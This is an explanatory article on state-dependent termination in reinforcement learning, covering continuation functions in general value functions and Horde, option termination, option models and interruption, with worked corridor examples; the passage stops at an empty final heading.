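# State-dependent termination in general value functions and options

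## Value functions, discounting as a chance of stopping, and options

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. Much of what an agent can usefully learn concerns a limited stretch of time, such as how far a robot will roll before it hits a wall or how to get it through a door. State-dependent termination determines where the stretch ends, using a function that gives, for each state of the world, the probability that the prediction or behaviour stops when the agent arrives there.

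General value functions and options both rely on such a function. A general value function is a prediction about any signal a designer chooses, and Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011) proposed it in *Horde* as a way for a robot to store knowledge. An option is a self-contained piece of behaviour that Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, added to the single actions available to an agent. White (2016), in *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning*, remarked that the two overlap a good deal and that differences in terminology hide the connection.

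### States, policies and values

At each discrete time step, the agent is in a state, which describes its situation, and chooses an action. One step later it receives a numerical reward and enters a new state. This produces the sequence S₀, A₀, R₁, S₁, A₁, R₂, .... The usual model of the world, the Markov decision process (MDP), assumes that the probabilities of the next reward and state depend only on the current state and action. The state must therefore include all information from the past that is relevant to predicting the future. This is a strong assumption for a real robot, whose sensors detect only part of its surroundings.

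A policy is a rule for acting: it gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the quantity the agent tries to make large, the sum of its future rewards with later ones usually counting for less:

G = R₁ + γ₀R₂ + γ₀²R₃ + …

The base discount γ₀ is a constant between 0 and 1. Some tasks come in episodes, like games of chess, each ending with a reset to a starting position. In tasks that go on indefinitely, a γ₀ below 1 keeps the sum finite.

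The value function of a policy, v(s), is the expected return of an agent that starts in state s and follows that policy. An optimal policy is one whose value no other policy exceeds in any state. Values in neighbouring states constrain each other, because the return from now equals the next reward plus γ₀ times the return from the next state:

v(s) = E[R₁ + γ₀v(S₁) | S₀ = s]

This is the Bellman equation, and temporal-difference learning turns it into an update. The agent keeps an estimate V of the value function. After a single step, without waiting for the final outcome, it moves V(S₀) part of the way towards the target R₁ + γ₀V(S₁), which uses one more step of experience. For example, if V(S₀) is 2, the reward is 0, V(S₁) is 3 and γ₀ is 0.9, the target is 2.7, and an agent that moves halfway revises V(S₀) to 2.35.

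In off-policy learning, an agent learns about one policy, called the target policy, while following a different one, called the behaviour policy. A robot with many predictions to learn generally has to learn this way, since each prediction may concern a different way of acting and the robot can act in only one way at a time. Sutton and colleagues point out in the Horde paper that the robot's actions will match any given target policy only occasionally, and rarely for more than a few steps in a row. Temporal-difference methods can learn from these short stretches if they correct for the mismatch between the policies. The basic correction weights each step by the target policy's probability of the action taken, divided by the behaviour policy's probability of that action. If the target policy always goes right and the behaviour policy goes right half the time, a step to the right has a weight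 of 2 and a step to the left has a weight of 0. The correction needs samples of every action the target policy might take, so the behaviour policy must take each of them at least sometimes.

### A discount as a chance of stopping

*Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) gives two reasons for counting later rewards less. The first comes from economics, where money now is worth more than money next year. The second is that somebody may switch the robot off, or its engine may fail, before a later reward arrives. Under this second interpretation, every reward keeps its full value, but the chance of collecting it shrinks the later it arrives.

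If an undiscounted sum of rewards stops with probability 1−γ₀ after each reward, independently of the rewards, its expected value equals that of the same sum discounted by γ₀ without stopping.

1. The sum includes the reward Rₖ only if it has survived k−1 tosses. The tosses are independent, so this has probability γ₀ᵏ⁻¹. The first reward is always in.
2. The coin is also independent of the states and rewards. The expected contribution of Rₖ is therefore its chance of inclusion times its expected size, γ₀ᵏ⁻¹E[Rₖ].
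3. Adding the contributions gives E[R₁] + γ₀E[R₂] + γ₀²E[R₃] + …, which is the expected discounted return.

The infinite sum converges when rewards are bounded and γ₀ is below 1. Dewanto and Gallagher take the same identity from a 1994 textbook by Martin Puterman and state it in terms of a geometrically distributed stopping time. The average number of rewards collected is 1/(1−γ₀), so a discount of 0.9 gives an average horizon of 10 steps and a discount of 0.99 gives 100.

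The discounted return and the randomly stopped sum agree only in expectation. If every reward is 1 and γ₀ is 0.9, the discounted return is 10 on every run. The randomly stopped sum also averages 10, but it equals 1 in a tenth of runs and has a standard deviation of about 9.5. This variance doesn't affect the definition of a value function, which is an expectation, but it does matter for learning one. Algorithms therefore multiply by the discount instead of sampling whether to stop, and the environment keeps running.

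### Letting the chance depend on the state

A constant γ₀ makes the end equally likely everywhere. Dewanto and Gallagher warn that this may misdescribe cases in which stopping depends on where the agent is or what it does, and such cases are easy to find: a robot is more likely to come to grief on a staircase than on a carpet. The remedy is to replace the constant with a function. Let γ(s), the continuation function, be the probability that the sum goes on after arrival in state s. Along a given path, the reward Rₖ then carries the weight

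γ(S₁) × γ(S₂) × … × γ(Sₖ₋₁)

which is the chance of having survived each state on the way. If γ(s) equals γ₀ in every state, the product is γ₀ᵏ⁻¹ again. If γ(s) is 1 everywhere except at one place, where it is 0, the sum counts every reward in full until the agent reaches that place and nothing afterwards.

The idea of discounting as a chance of stopping is older than reinforcement learning. *Blackwell-Optimal Strategies in Priority Mean-Payoff Games* (2010) traces it to the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, who interpreted discounted games as games that may stop at any move, with a probability that can differ from state to state. Shapley's games are sure to end because every state has a positive chance of stopping. A continuation function, however, may equal 1 in some states, and the total may then grow without limit unless the policy brings the agent to a state where the sum can stop.

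The main novelty of a state-dependent discount γ(s) is that, unlike a constant discount, it lets the policy affect how long the sum lasts, and so how much of the future counts, by influencing which states the agent visits.

The Horde paper calls γ a termination function, although γ(s) is the probability of continuing, so "continuation function" is a clearer name. The paper defines a prediction by γ, a policy, a signal to add up, and an amount to credit at the end.

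White treats γ(s) as part of the task, not the environment or the agent. The environment consists of states, actions and transition probabilities. Each task adds its own rewards and discounts, so one environment can support any number of tasks, each with its own termination conditions. A constant discount is the special case in which γ(s) is the same in every state.

Experience will correct a wrong value estimate, but no observation can show that the continuation function is wrong, because that function is part of the question the estimate answers. This hardly matters when a designer writes the function by hand, because the designer knows what the prediction is for. An agent that has to find the function itself needs some standard for judging one ending better than another, and it is far from obvious what that standard should be. This leaves two questions about a state-dependent stopping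 rule: what it specifies, and what happens when an agent learns it.

### Options

The second question has mostly been studied in connection with options. An option consists of an initiation set of states in which it may start, a policy that selects actions while it runs, and a termination function, β(s), that gives the probability that it stops on arrival in state s. By contrast, γ is a probability of continuing.

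A termination function can end an option on failure as well as on success. In the options paper, Sutton and colleagues give the example of a robot that docks with its battery charger. A programmer might write the docking policy only for states in which the charger is in sight. The initiation set would be those states, and β would be 1 wherever the robot has docked or lost sight of the charger.

Something has to choose among the options, and this is the job of a policy over options. Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016), in *The Option-Critic Architecture*, use the name call-and-return for the standard way of running the two levels together:

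1. In the current state, the policy over options picks an option.
2. The option's own policy picks an action, and the world moves to a new state s.
3. With probability β(s) the option stops, and the policy over options picks again, possibly the same option. Otherwise the option keeps control and its policy picks the next action.

A decade later, *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (2026) describes the same cycle, in which the upper level hands control to an option and regains it when the option terminates. Unless the designer lets the upper level interrupt a running option, the termination probability β alone determines when the agent can choose again within an episode. The end of an episode also ends the running option. A single action can be treated as an option with β = 1 in every state, so it lasts exactly one step.

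An option that lasts more than one step gives the agent a kind of memory. When a robot has its hand around a cup, the right movement depends on where the hand is and on whether the current option is to pick the cup up or put it down. But the option's stopping rule depends only on the current state, so it cannot end the option after ten steps unless the state includes a clock. Sutton and colleagues therefore also allow options whose policy and termination depend on everything that has happened since the option began.

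*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that learned termination functions are commonly sigmoids, smooth curves between 0 and 1, while other systems use fixed rules, learned durations, thresholds or triggering events. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), a survey of the field, reports that researchers often don't restrict initiation sets and let every option start anywhere, as Bacon and colleagues do.

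The benefit of options is speed, not a higher best return. As Sutton and colleagues acknowledge, a good enough policy over single actions can match any result that options can reach. The standard illustration is Four Rooms, a small grid world divided by walls into four rooms, with single-cell hallways connecting each room to its two neighbours. The agent can try to move up, down, left or right. It goes the intended way with probability 2/3 and in each of the other three directions with probability 1/9, staying put if a wall is in the way.

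The experiment used eight ready-made options, two per room, each of which walks to one of the room's hallways. Each option's β is 0 inside its room and 1 everywhere else, including the hallways. Values were computed by repeated sweeps over all the cells, with the goal in a hallway. Correct values spread from the goal by one cell per sweep with single actions, but covered the whole grid in two sweeps with the hallway options.

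The advantage depended on where the options stopped. When the goal was in the middle of a room, no hallway option ended at it, so planning with those options alone could never fully solve the task. In a learning experiment with the same goal, an agent restricted to hallway options could at best run back and forth between hallways and sometimes stumble on the goal. Adding the single actions back fixed the problem.

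Four Rooms is too large to work through by hand, so this example uses a corridor of six cells. The states are the cells, numbered 1 to 6 from left to right, and the two actions move a robot one cell left or right. There is a doorway at cell 4 and a charger at cell 6. Moves are deterministic, and moving left in cell 1 leaves the robot where it is. Each prediction or option adds its own rewards and endings.

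## The continuation function of a general value function

An ordinary value function predicts the reward of the agent's main task. In the Horde paper, Sutton and colleagues kept the mathematics and let the designer choose every ingredient. A general value function (GVF) has four ingredients, which they call its question functions:

- the policy π, the way of acting whose consequences the prediction concerns;
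- the continuation function γ(s), the probability that the prediction goes on after arrival in state s;
- the cumulant c(s), the signal that the prediction adds up in place of the reward;
- the stopping value z(s), the amount that the prediction adds if it ends on arrival in s. The paper's name for it is the terminal reward.

A program playing a game worth +1 for a win and −1 for a loss can also predict how many more moves the game will last. Sutton and colleagues express this question with a cumulant of 1 and a stopping value of 0. The four functions together determine an exact number for every state, which the agent learns to estimate. The agent can check its estimate against its later sensor readings, so nobody has to label the data. Sutton and colleagues consider this the main attraction of GVFs as a way of storing knowledge.

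The paper defines a value q(s, a) for each pair of a state and a first action. The derivation below uses the simpler v(s), in which the policy also picks the first action.

### From a random ending to a product

Sutton and colleagues define the return of a GVF as a sum that ends at a random time T:

G = C₁ + C₂ + … + C_T + z(S_T)

Here Cₖ is the cumulant c(Sₖ). The coin-tossing argument for a constant discount carries over: on a given path, Cₖ has the weight Γₖ = γ(S₁) × … × γ(Sₖ₋₁), with Γ₁ = 1. The stopping value needs one more term. The prediction ends exactly at Sₖ if it survives that long and then stops, which has probability Γₖ(1−γ(Sₖ)), and in that case it adds z(Sₖ). Adding up these contributions and averaging over paths gives

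E[G] = E[ Σₖ Γₖ ( Cₖ + (1−γ(Sₖ)) z(Sₖ) ) ]

Because the stopping value z(s) always appears multiplied by 1−γ(s), a designer could add that product to the cumulant and drop z. Schlegel, Jacobsen and colleagues (2018), in *General Value Function Networks*, accordingly use only a policy, a cumulant and a continuation function. *Self-Supervised Auxiliary Task Discovery for Stable Reinforcement Learning in Stock Trading* (2026) also uses the product form without a separate stopping value, and combines it with methods for an agent to generate its own questions. Keeping z separate is convenient when the designer wants to change where a prediction ends without rewriting the cumulant.

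Splitting off the first step of the sum gives a Bellman equation:

v(s) = E[ C₁ + (1−γ(S₁)) z(S₁) + γ(S₁) v(S₁) | S₀ = s ]

The continuation function γ is evaluated at S₁, the state the agent arrives in after leaving s. If γ(S₁) is 0, the value of S₁ has no effect on the value of s. In White's 2016 paper, γ can depend on the whole transition, including the state the agent leaves and the action it takes.

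### Endings that reset nothing

When an episode ends, the world resets. Sutton and colleagues use the term pseudo-termination for termination without this reset. In their example of a race, one prediction can end at the halfway point while the runners carry on. Another prediction is for a racer's spouse, who may care only about when the racer comes home for dinner, so it would continue past the finish line until then. Both predictions concern the same actions and the same sequence of states.

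A state where the world really ends has value 0 because nothing follows it. The world continues after a pseudo-termination, so the stopping state has its own value, which belongs to a new run of the same prediction. For example, when the racer sits down to dinner, the spouse might predict that the next homecoming is perhaps a day away.

### The corridor with a doorway

Suppose the robot starts in cell 1 of the six-cell corridor and always moves right, and the prediction is the number of steps it will take to reach the doorway at cell 4. The cumulant is 1 everywhere, the stopping value is 0, γ(4) is 0 and γ is 1 in all other cells. The robot collects 1 on arriving in each of cells 2, 3 and 4. The prediction ends at cell 4, so its value is 3.

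Now let γ be 0.9 in every cell except the doorway, so that the prediction may also end by chance on the way.

| Robot arrives in | Chance that the prediction is still running | Chance that it ends there |
|---|---|---|
| cell 2 | 1 | 0.1 |
| cell 3 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| cell 4 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The product form adds the probabilities that the prediction is still running at each step, 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. The randomly stopped sum is 1, 2 or 3, with the probabilities in the right-hand column, and its average is 0.1 + 0.18 + 2.43, which is also 2.71. The value is now the expected number of steps until the robot reaches the doorway or the prediction ends by chance, whichever comes first, rather than the time to the doorway.

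With the same termination, the value function predicts whether the robot reaches the doorway if the cumulant is 0 and the stopping value is 1 at the doorway and 0 elsewhere. When γ is 0.9 outside the doorway, the value is 0.81, the probability that the prediction lasts until cell 4. If γ were 1 there, the value would be 1, the probability that the robot reaches the doorway.

Schlegel and colleagues pose a similar question without a stopping value. In their Compass World, a grid whose walls have different colours, the agent sees only the colour directly in front of it. To express the probability of seeing red after going forward to the wall, they set the cumulant to 1 when the agent sees red and 0 otherwise, and keep γ at 1 until the agent reaches the wall, where it becomes 0. For the probability of seeing red within about ten steps, they suggest γ = 0.9 until the agent sees it. This weights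 later sightings gradually less, with no cutoff at ten steps, so a first sight of red counts as 0.81 on the third step and still counts as about 0.05 on the thirtieth.

### Questions with no finite answer

If the robot always moves left, it ends up against the wall in cell 1 and never reaches the doorway. With a cumulant of 1 and γ = 1 outside cell 4, the sum grows without limit. Setting γ to 0.9 in those cells gives a finite answer of 10 steps, but that number comes entirely from the discount.

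Even the policy of moving right gives a finite time to the doorway only from some cells. Suppose the robot stays in cell 6 once it gets there. From cell 1 it reaches the doorway in 3 steps, but from cell 4 it moves on and never returns to the doorway, so the time is infinite. A learner with a separate estimate for each cell would still get cells 1 to 3 right, because γ(4) = 0 keeps the value of cell 4 out of their estimates, but its estimates for the other cells would keep growing. If the estimates shared weights, as they do in most large systems, the growing ones could make the estimates for cells 1 to 3 inaccurate too.

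With finitely many states and bounded cumulants, the value is finite if the prediction has some chance of eventually ending from every state. If that chance is at least p within n steps, wherever the robot is, then the probability that the prediction is still running after m stretches of n steps is at most (1−p)ᵐ, and its expected length is at most n/p. Schlegel and colleagues state the condition in terms of the policy, which should be certain to visit a state where γ is below 1. The Bellman equation then has exactly one solution, and repeated sweeps converge to it. In an infinite state space, certain termination does not guarantee a finite expected length. A robot that steps left or right at random in an endless corridor is certain to reach any given doorway eventually, but its expected time to get there is infinite.

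The Bellman equation can also fail to determine the value when the value is finite. Suppose the cumulant is 0, the stopping value at the doorway is 1, and γ = 1 elsewhere. The robot that always moves left never reaches the doorway, so the correct value is 0. But the equation for cell 1 reduces to v(1) = v(1), which any number satisfies, so temporal-difference learning would leave the estimate for cell 1 at its initial value.

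Predictions that depend on one another can also diverge. Schlegel and colleagues give an example of two GVFs, each with the other's value as its cumulant, that diverge under repeated sweeps even though every γ is 0.95. A sweep can replace each value with 0.95 times itself plus the other value, which multiplies their sum by 1.95. Schlegel and colleagues also prove convergence for networks of predictions without such loops, provided each cumulant is a linear function of the other predictions' values.

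### Learning many answers at once

Horde is an architecture for learning large numbers of GVFs from one stream of experience. Each GVF has its own small learner, called a demon. A prediction demon estimates the consequences of a given policy. A control demon's target policy always picks the action with the highest current estimate, so the demon learns how to make its return large. Demons can also use each other's estimates. One might learn to predict the chance of a high bump sensor reading within a few seconds, as a measure of being near an obstacle. Another could use that estimate as its stopping value and learn whether following a wall to its end leads to an obstacle.

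All the demons learn from whatever the robot is doing, so most of them learn off-policy. Ordinary temporal-difference methods can become unstable when they combine off-policy learning with approximate values. Horde therefore uses GQ(λ), an algorithm that Hamid Maei and Sutton published in 2010.

GQ(λ) describes a state and action by a list of numbers, the features φ(S, A), and estimates q(S, A) as the weighted sum θ·φ(S, A). It also keeps a trace e, a fading record of recent features, so that a surprise now can correct the estimates that led up to it. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, controls how fast the record fades. When the robot takes action A in state S and arrives in S′, the algorithm goes through these steps:

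1. It averages the features of the actions available in S′, weighting each by its probability under the target policy. Call the average φ̄, so that θ·φ̄ is the estimated value of S′.
2. It computes the error, the difference between the new target and the old estimate:
   δ = c(S′) + (1−γ(S′)) z(S′) + γ(S′) θ·φ̄ − θ·φ(S, A)
3. It updates the trace, where ρ is the probability ratio that corrects for off-policy learning:
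   e ← φ(S, A) + γ(S) λ ρ e
4. It moves the weights, with step size α:
   θ ← θ + α[ δe − γ(S′)(1−λ)(w·e)φ̄ ]
5. It updates a second set of weights w, with its own step size α′:
   w ← w + α′[ δe − (w·φ(S, A))φ(S, A) ]

The second set of weights, w, keeps learning stable. With λ = 0, w·φ is a running estimate of the expected error given the current features, and the term with w in step 4 uses this estimate to correct the direction of the update. *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning* (White, Modayil and Sutton, 2012) explains the corresponding weights in a related algorithm, GTD(λ), as an estimate of the average update adjusted for correlations between features. The computation per step grows linearly with the number of features.

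Pseudo-termination affects the algorithm only through the error and the trace. The error uses γ(S′), the continuation at the state of arrival. If γ(S′) is 0, the target is the cumulant plus the stopping value, and the estimate for S′ drops out. The trace uses the same value one step later, when that state has become S. A γ(S) of 0 erases the trace from earlier steps, so later errors cannot change the estimates for steps taken before the termination.

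Suppose the robot in the corridor moves left or right with equal probability while learning about always moving right. Each pair of cell and action has its own feature, γ is 0.9 outside the doorway, and λ is 0.4. If the robot goes right from cell 1 and then right from cell 2, the ratio ρ for the second move is 2, so the move from cell 1 stays in the trace with weight 0.9 × 0.4 × 2 = 0.72. If it had gone left from cell 2, ρ would have been 0 and the trace would have lost the earlier move. When the robot later steps from cell 3 into the doorway at cell 4, the error is 1 minus the old estimate for cell 3. The estimate for cell 4 doesn't affect the error because γ(4) = 0, and this same zero clears the trace on the robot's next move. A ratio of 0 clears the trace because the robot's action doesn't match the policy it is learning about, whereas a γ of 0 clears it because the question ends at that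 cell.

### The Critterbot experiments

Sutton and colleagues tested Horde on the Critterbot, a comma-shaped robot with three wheels and sensors for light, heat, magnetic fields, nearby obstacles and the state of its motors.

A single demon learned to predict the time before the robot would hit an obstacle. Its target policy was to drive forward, its cumulant was 1 and its stopping value was 0. The continuation function was 0 when the reading of the front infrared proximity sensor exceeded a threshold, and 1 otherwise. The robot cycled between driving forward, reversing and resting, in time steps of about 30 milliseconds. The only features were 26 ranges of the same sensor's reading. For three of these ranges, the paper compares the predictions with the number of steps the robot actually took, and they agree closely.

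Another demon predicted how long the robot would take to stop. The target policy always took the stop action, and γ was 1 until a wheel's speed fell below a threshold, then 0. The robot alternated between spinning at full speed and resting, first on carpet, then suspended in the air, then on a wooden floor. Its stopping time changed with each condition, and the demon's estimates adjusted to match. The continuation function stayed the same throughout, because its definition of stopping did not depend on what the robot was resting on.

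In a larger experiment, eight control demons learned in parallel for 100,000 steps of a tenth of a second each, a little under three hours. Each learned to maximise the reading of a different sensor: four infrared proximity sensors, a magnetometer, a wheel-speed sensor, a heat sensor and a detector for the charging station's beacon. The robot rotated left, rotated right or stopped at random, with a bias towards repeating its last action. Periodically, the researchers switched learning off and gave each demon control for 250 steps, ten times from each of three starting angles. All eight came close to the best possible performance. A single demon in control of the robot needed about 25,000 steps to learn a comparable policy, so training all eight one after another would have taken about 200,000 steps, twice as many as training them in parallel.

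In the light-seeking experiment, the robot moved around its pen for about 8.5 hours, choosing at random among 27 combinations of wheel speeds. The researchers recorded 61,200 steps and trained a control demon on the recording in two passes, with the front light sensor as cumulant. When placed in the middle of the pen facing away from a lamp, the robot typically turned at once and drove to the lamp. Over seven pairs of runs, its light readings averaged far higher under the learned policy than under random behaviour.

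Only the obstacle and stopping predictions used a state-dependent γ. The eight control demons had a constant γ of 0.98 and the light seeker a constant 0.9, and the stopping value was always 0 for both. State-dependent termination was therefore tested only on demons learning one at a time, while the demons that learned in parallel had constant discounts. The conditions for testing it were also favourable, because the sensor that determined when a prediction ended supplied the features for that prediction. Predicting a distant doorway from ambiguous camera images would be much harder for a robot.

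### Larger numbers and later uses

The next year, the same laboratory showed that the approach scales. In *Acquiring a Broad Range of Empirical Knowledge in Real Time* (Modayil, White and colleagues, 2012), a wall-following robot learned 2,160 predictions at once, updating all of them ten times a second on a laptop. The predictions covered all 53 of the robot's sensor and software signals and 487 randomly chosen features, each at four time scales from 0.1 to 8 seconds. After three hours and twenty minutes, every prediction beat the best constant guess. However, all the predictions were about the robot's actual behaviour, and each had a constant γ.

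White and colleagues moved to off-policy learning, with 795 questions formed from five policies, 53 sensors and three values of γ. The robot behaved at random for 7.3 hours, interrupting this every few seconds to follow one of the policies as a test. On average the predictions explained a substantial part of the variation in the returns, and none diverged. Earlier runs with more aggressive step sizes had diverged, so the algorithm alone did not guarantee stability. The researchers then scaled up to 1,000 questions about 1,000 randomly generated policies. Testing each policy on the robot would have taken too long, so they tracked learning with a running estimate of the error that the algorithm minimises. Again, γ was constant for each question.

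Modayil and colleagues also tried a state-dependent γ, to predict how much power the motors would use until a light sensor reached its maximum. They set γ to 0.95 before the sensor saturated and 0 when it did, and the predictions matched the returns. They proposed a similar formula for a motor's temperature when the sensor saturates, with cumulant 0, the same γ and the motor's temperature as the stopping value. But a γ of 0.95 gives the prediction a 5% chance of ending at every step before saturation, and the stopping value applies at those endings too. The formula therefore gives the expected temperature at saturation or at a chance ending, whichever comes first. Setting γ to 1 until saturation would give the temperature they described, as long as the sensor is sure to saturate eventually.

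Industrial applications have used both constant and state-dependent γ. Janjua, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *GVFs in the Real World*, used a constant γ to predict discounted sums of sensor readings at a drinking-water treatment plant. These predictions had lower errors than forecasts of the reading a fixed number of steps ahead. Yan, Sarabi and colleagues (2026), in *General Value Functions for Remaining Useful Life and Failure-Mode Prediction*, needed a state-dependent γ to predict how long a machine would run before it failed. As in the corridor example, the cumulant is 1 for each step of operation, and γ = 0 on arrival in a failed state.

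A conventional method learns from complete histories, in which the time of failure is known. Temporal-difference learning can also use a fragment that ends while the machine is still running, because the Bellman equation links each state to the next. Yan and colleagues compared the two on NASA's simulated jet engines, using the same neural network design for both. With complete histories, the average error on the four datasets was 20% to 22% of an engine's lifetime for the temporal-difference method and 22% to 29% for the conventional one. When they trained on anonymous fragments, using a tenth of the available pool, the errors were 23% to 26% for the temporal-difference method and 41% to 65% for the conventional one. The researchers chose both methods' settings by their error on the test engines, so the figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

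They trained with γ = 0.995 instead of 1 before failure, then converted the discounted prediction into a number of steps. In the corridor, where γ is 0.9, the same conversion turns 2.71 into exactly 3. The conversion is exact only when the number of steps to the end is certain. If the robot took either 1 step or 5 with equal probability, the mean would still be 3, but the conversion would give about 2.79.

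Discounting also distorts predictions of how a machine will fail. Yan and colleagues show that with γ below 1, the scores for different kinds of failure are biased towards those that happen sooner. Suppose two kinds are equally likely, one after 10 steps and the other after 200. With γ = 0.995, the earlier one gets about 72% of the total score. The scores are correct probabilities only if γ is 1 until the machine fails and the machine is certain to fail eventually.

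## The termination function of an option, and how it differs from a discount

A GVF can end without affecting the robot, but when an option ends, the policy over options has to pick what the robot does next. An agent that plans with options therefore has to predict where each option will end, how long it will take, and how much reward the agent will collect on the way.

### Option models

In the options paper, Sutton and colleagues prove that an MDP with a fixed set of options is a semi-Markov decision process, a decision problem in which actions take varying amounts of time. The existing theory of such problems supplies the right kind of model for an option, and it has two parts. Let K be the number of steps that option o runs for when it starts in state s. The reward model is the expected discounted reward over those steps:

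r(s,o) = E[R₁ + γ₀R₂ + … + γ₀ᴷ⁻¹R_K]

The transition model gives a number for each state x in which the option might stop:

p(x|s,o) = Σₖ γ₀ᵏ × Pr(o stops in x after k steps)

This number is the chance of stopping in x, reduced for the time it takes. The numbers for all states x add up to the expected value of γ₀ᴷ, which is always less than 1 when γ₀ is below 1.

For example, suppose the robot receives a reward of −1 for every step in the corridor and γ₀ is 0.9. A door option moves the robot right and stops at the doorway, so β(4) = 1 and β is 0 in the other cells. From cell 1, the option runs for three steps. Its reward model at cell 1 is −(1 + 0.9 + 0.81) = −2.71, and its transition model is 0.9³ = 0.729 for cell 4 and 0 for every other cell.

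Both parts satisfy recursive equations, which come from looking one step ahead:

r(s,o) = E[ R₁ + γ₀(1−β(S₁)) r(S₁,o) ]

p(x|s,o) = E[ γ₀β(S₁)·1(S₁=x) + γ₀(1−β(S₁)) p(x|S₁,o) ]

The option's policy picks the action, and 1(S₁=x) equals 1 if the robot has arrived in x and 0 otherwise. The option stops on arrival with probability β(S₁), in which case the prediction depends only on whether S₁ is x. Otherwise the option continues, and the rest of the prediction is the model's prediction from S₁.

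Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019) point out in *The Termination Critic* that the transition equation looks like a Bellman equation in which β affects both the immediate reward and the discount. An agent can therefore learn an option's model by temporal-difference learning, and after each step it can update the model of every option whose policy would have taken the same action. A more obvious method is to run the option to its end many times from each state and average the outcomes, but each run yields only one example, and only for the option that was running. Sutton and colleagues compared the two methods in Four Rooms, with a robot that chose at random among single actions and hallway options. Averaged over the eight hallway options and 30 repetitions, the temporal-difference method learned the models significantly faster. It works only for options whose policy and termination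 depend on the current state alone, and their version also needs each option's policy to be deterministic.

### Planning with the models

Let Q(s,o) be the value of starting option o in state s and then following the policy over options, μ, once o has stopped. Let V(s) be the value of choosing an option afresh in s, which is the average of Q(s,o) over the options that μ may pick. The two parts of the model are enough to connect them:

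Q(s,o) = r(s,o) + Σₓ p(x|s,o) V(x)

A planner finds the best policy over a given set of options by repeatedly sweeping through the states and setting each V(s) to the maximum of the right-hand side over the options available in s.

Suppose that reaching the charger in cell 6 of the corridor is worth 10 from then on, and that a second option takes the robot there from the doorway in cell 4. This charger option takes two steps, so its reward model is −1.9 and its transition model is 0.81 for cell 6. The value of cell 4 is then −1.9 + 0.81 × 10 = 6.2, and the value of the door option in cell 1 is −2.71 + 0.729 × 6.2 = 1.81. Working backwards through the five single steps gives the same value, but planning with options takes only two calculations because the factor 0.729 already accounts for the three steps to the doorway.

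If the models are correct, the sweeps converge to the best value that any policy over these options can achieve, and the resulting plan achieves it. Sutton and colleagues contrast this with planning methods that simplify a problem by grouping states together, which generally can't guarantee their planned values even with correct models. A sweep with options may also take less computation. In Four Rooms, a planner restricted to hallway options had to consider two options per cell, each with two possible end states, instead of four actions with four possible outcomes each. But options don't always speed up planning, and the paper cites a finding by Hauskrecht and colleagues that extra options can slow it down when the initial value estimates are too optimistic.

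### Interrupting an option

A plan of this kind assumes that the robot runs every option until the option terminates. But the planner has computed Q and V for all the states on the way, so the robot can use them to decide whether to continue. The option advantage A(s,o) = Q(s,o) − V(s) is the value of continuing option o in state s minus the value of choosing again there. If A(s,o) is negative, the robot can expect to do better by dropping the option.

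Sutton and colleagues prove that it does. Take any policy over options μ, with its values Q and V. For each option, construct an interrupted version that has the same initiation set and the same policy, but whose termination probability is 1 in some or all of the states where A(s,o) < 0. Let the agent choose among the interrupted options with the same probabilities that μ gave the originals. Its value is then at least as high as before in every state, and strictly higher in every state from which it has some chance of actually interrupting an option. The proof goes as follows:

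1. Suppose the agent runs one interrupted option and then goes back to μ and the original options for good. If it meets no state where the interruption applies, the run is the same as before.
2. If it does meet such a state s, it stops and can expect V(s) from there. The original option would have stopped with probability β(s), which is also worth V(s), or continued, which is worth only Q(s,o). One interrupted option followed by μ is therefore worth at least as much as μ alone.
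3. The same argument applies to the next option, and to the one after it. Replacing the options one at a time never lowers the value, and in the limit every option is an interrupted one.

The paper's main illustration is a navigation task on a plane. A robot moves 0.01 in any direction at each step and has to reach a goal in as few steps as possible, so every step has a reward of −1 and γ₀ is 1. Seven landmarks are scattered over the plane, one of them at the goal. Each landmark has an option that heads straight for it, can start anywhere within a certain distance of it, and stops on arrival.

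Under the best plan that runs every option to its end, the robot travels from landmark to landmark and takes 600 steps. With interruption it takes 474, because it can turn towards the next landmark before reaching the current one. The shortest route using single actions takes 425 steps, so interruption removed 126 of the 175 unnecessary steps. The robot needed no further planning, only a comparison of values at each step, and Sutton and colleagues say the improvement takes almost no extra computation.

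In another example from the paper, a mass has to move along a line from rest at position 0 to rest at position 2. One option brings it to rest at 1, and another takes it from anywhere beyond 0.5 to rest at 2. The trip takes more than 200 steps if the options run to their ends, because the mass has to slow down almost completely at position 1 before it speeds up again. It takes 121 steps if the options can be interrupted.

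An agent could even switch at every step to whichever option has the highest value. No option would then have to run for more than one step at a time, but options would still be useful because the planner may find Q much faster with them than with single actions.

The theorem requires correct values in the states where the agent interrupts. An agent that is still learning has only estimates, and if its estimate of V(s) is too high, it may drop an option it should have kept. The theorem also guarantees an improvement only over the policy the agent started with. The interrupted route of 474 steps is still 49 steps longer than the best one.

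### What each quantity changes

An option's termination function β differs from a discount, even though option models multiply γ₀ by 1−β(s). For example, suppose the robot in the corridor is walking right and reaches the doorway.

If a prediction has γ(4) = 0, it stops counting at the doorway, and the robot walks on to cell 5 as it would have done anyway. (If the GVF belongs to a control demon, γ affects which policy the demon learns, but this doesn't affect the robot's behaviour until the demon is in control.) If the robot is running an option with β(4) = 1, the policy over options makes a new choice at the doorway, and the robot may turn round. Rewards still count towards the main task, whichever option collects them. The base discount γ₀ doesn't depend on the doorway. It is part of the main task, so changing it changes the task.

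Options also work in tasks that have no base discount. Wan, Naik and Sutton (2021), in *Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options*, consider tasks that never end, in which the aim is the highest average reward per step. Each option still has its termination function β, with the same meaning as before. But without γ₀ the transition model no longer reflects how long an option takes, so the option model needs its expected duration as a third part. The value of an option is then

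Q(s,o) = E[ total reward during o − r̄ × (number of steps) + V(state where o stops) ]

where r̄ is the average reward per step. Each step costs the agent what it could have earned on average in that time.

Wan and colleagues prove that their learning algorithm converges, assuming every option has a finite expected duration. Multiplying the estimate of r̄ by the number of steps an option actually took would magnify any error in that estimate when the option runs long. They therefore learn an estimate of the option's duration and scale the updates by it. They also extend interruption to this setting. In a version of Four Rooms where the robot had to reach a goal repeatedly, single actions and hallway options compared much as they had in the original experiments.

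### Writing an option's value as a GVF

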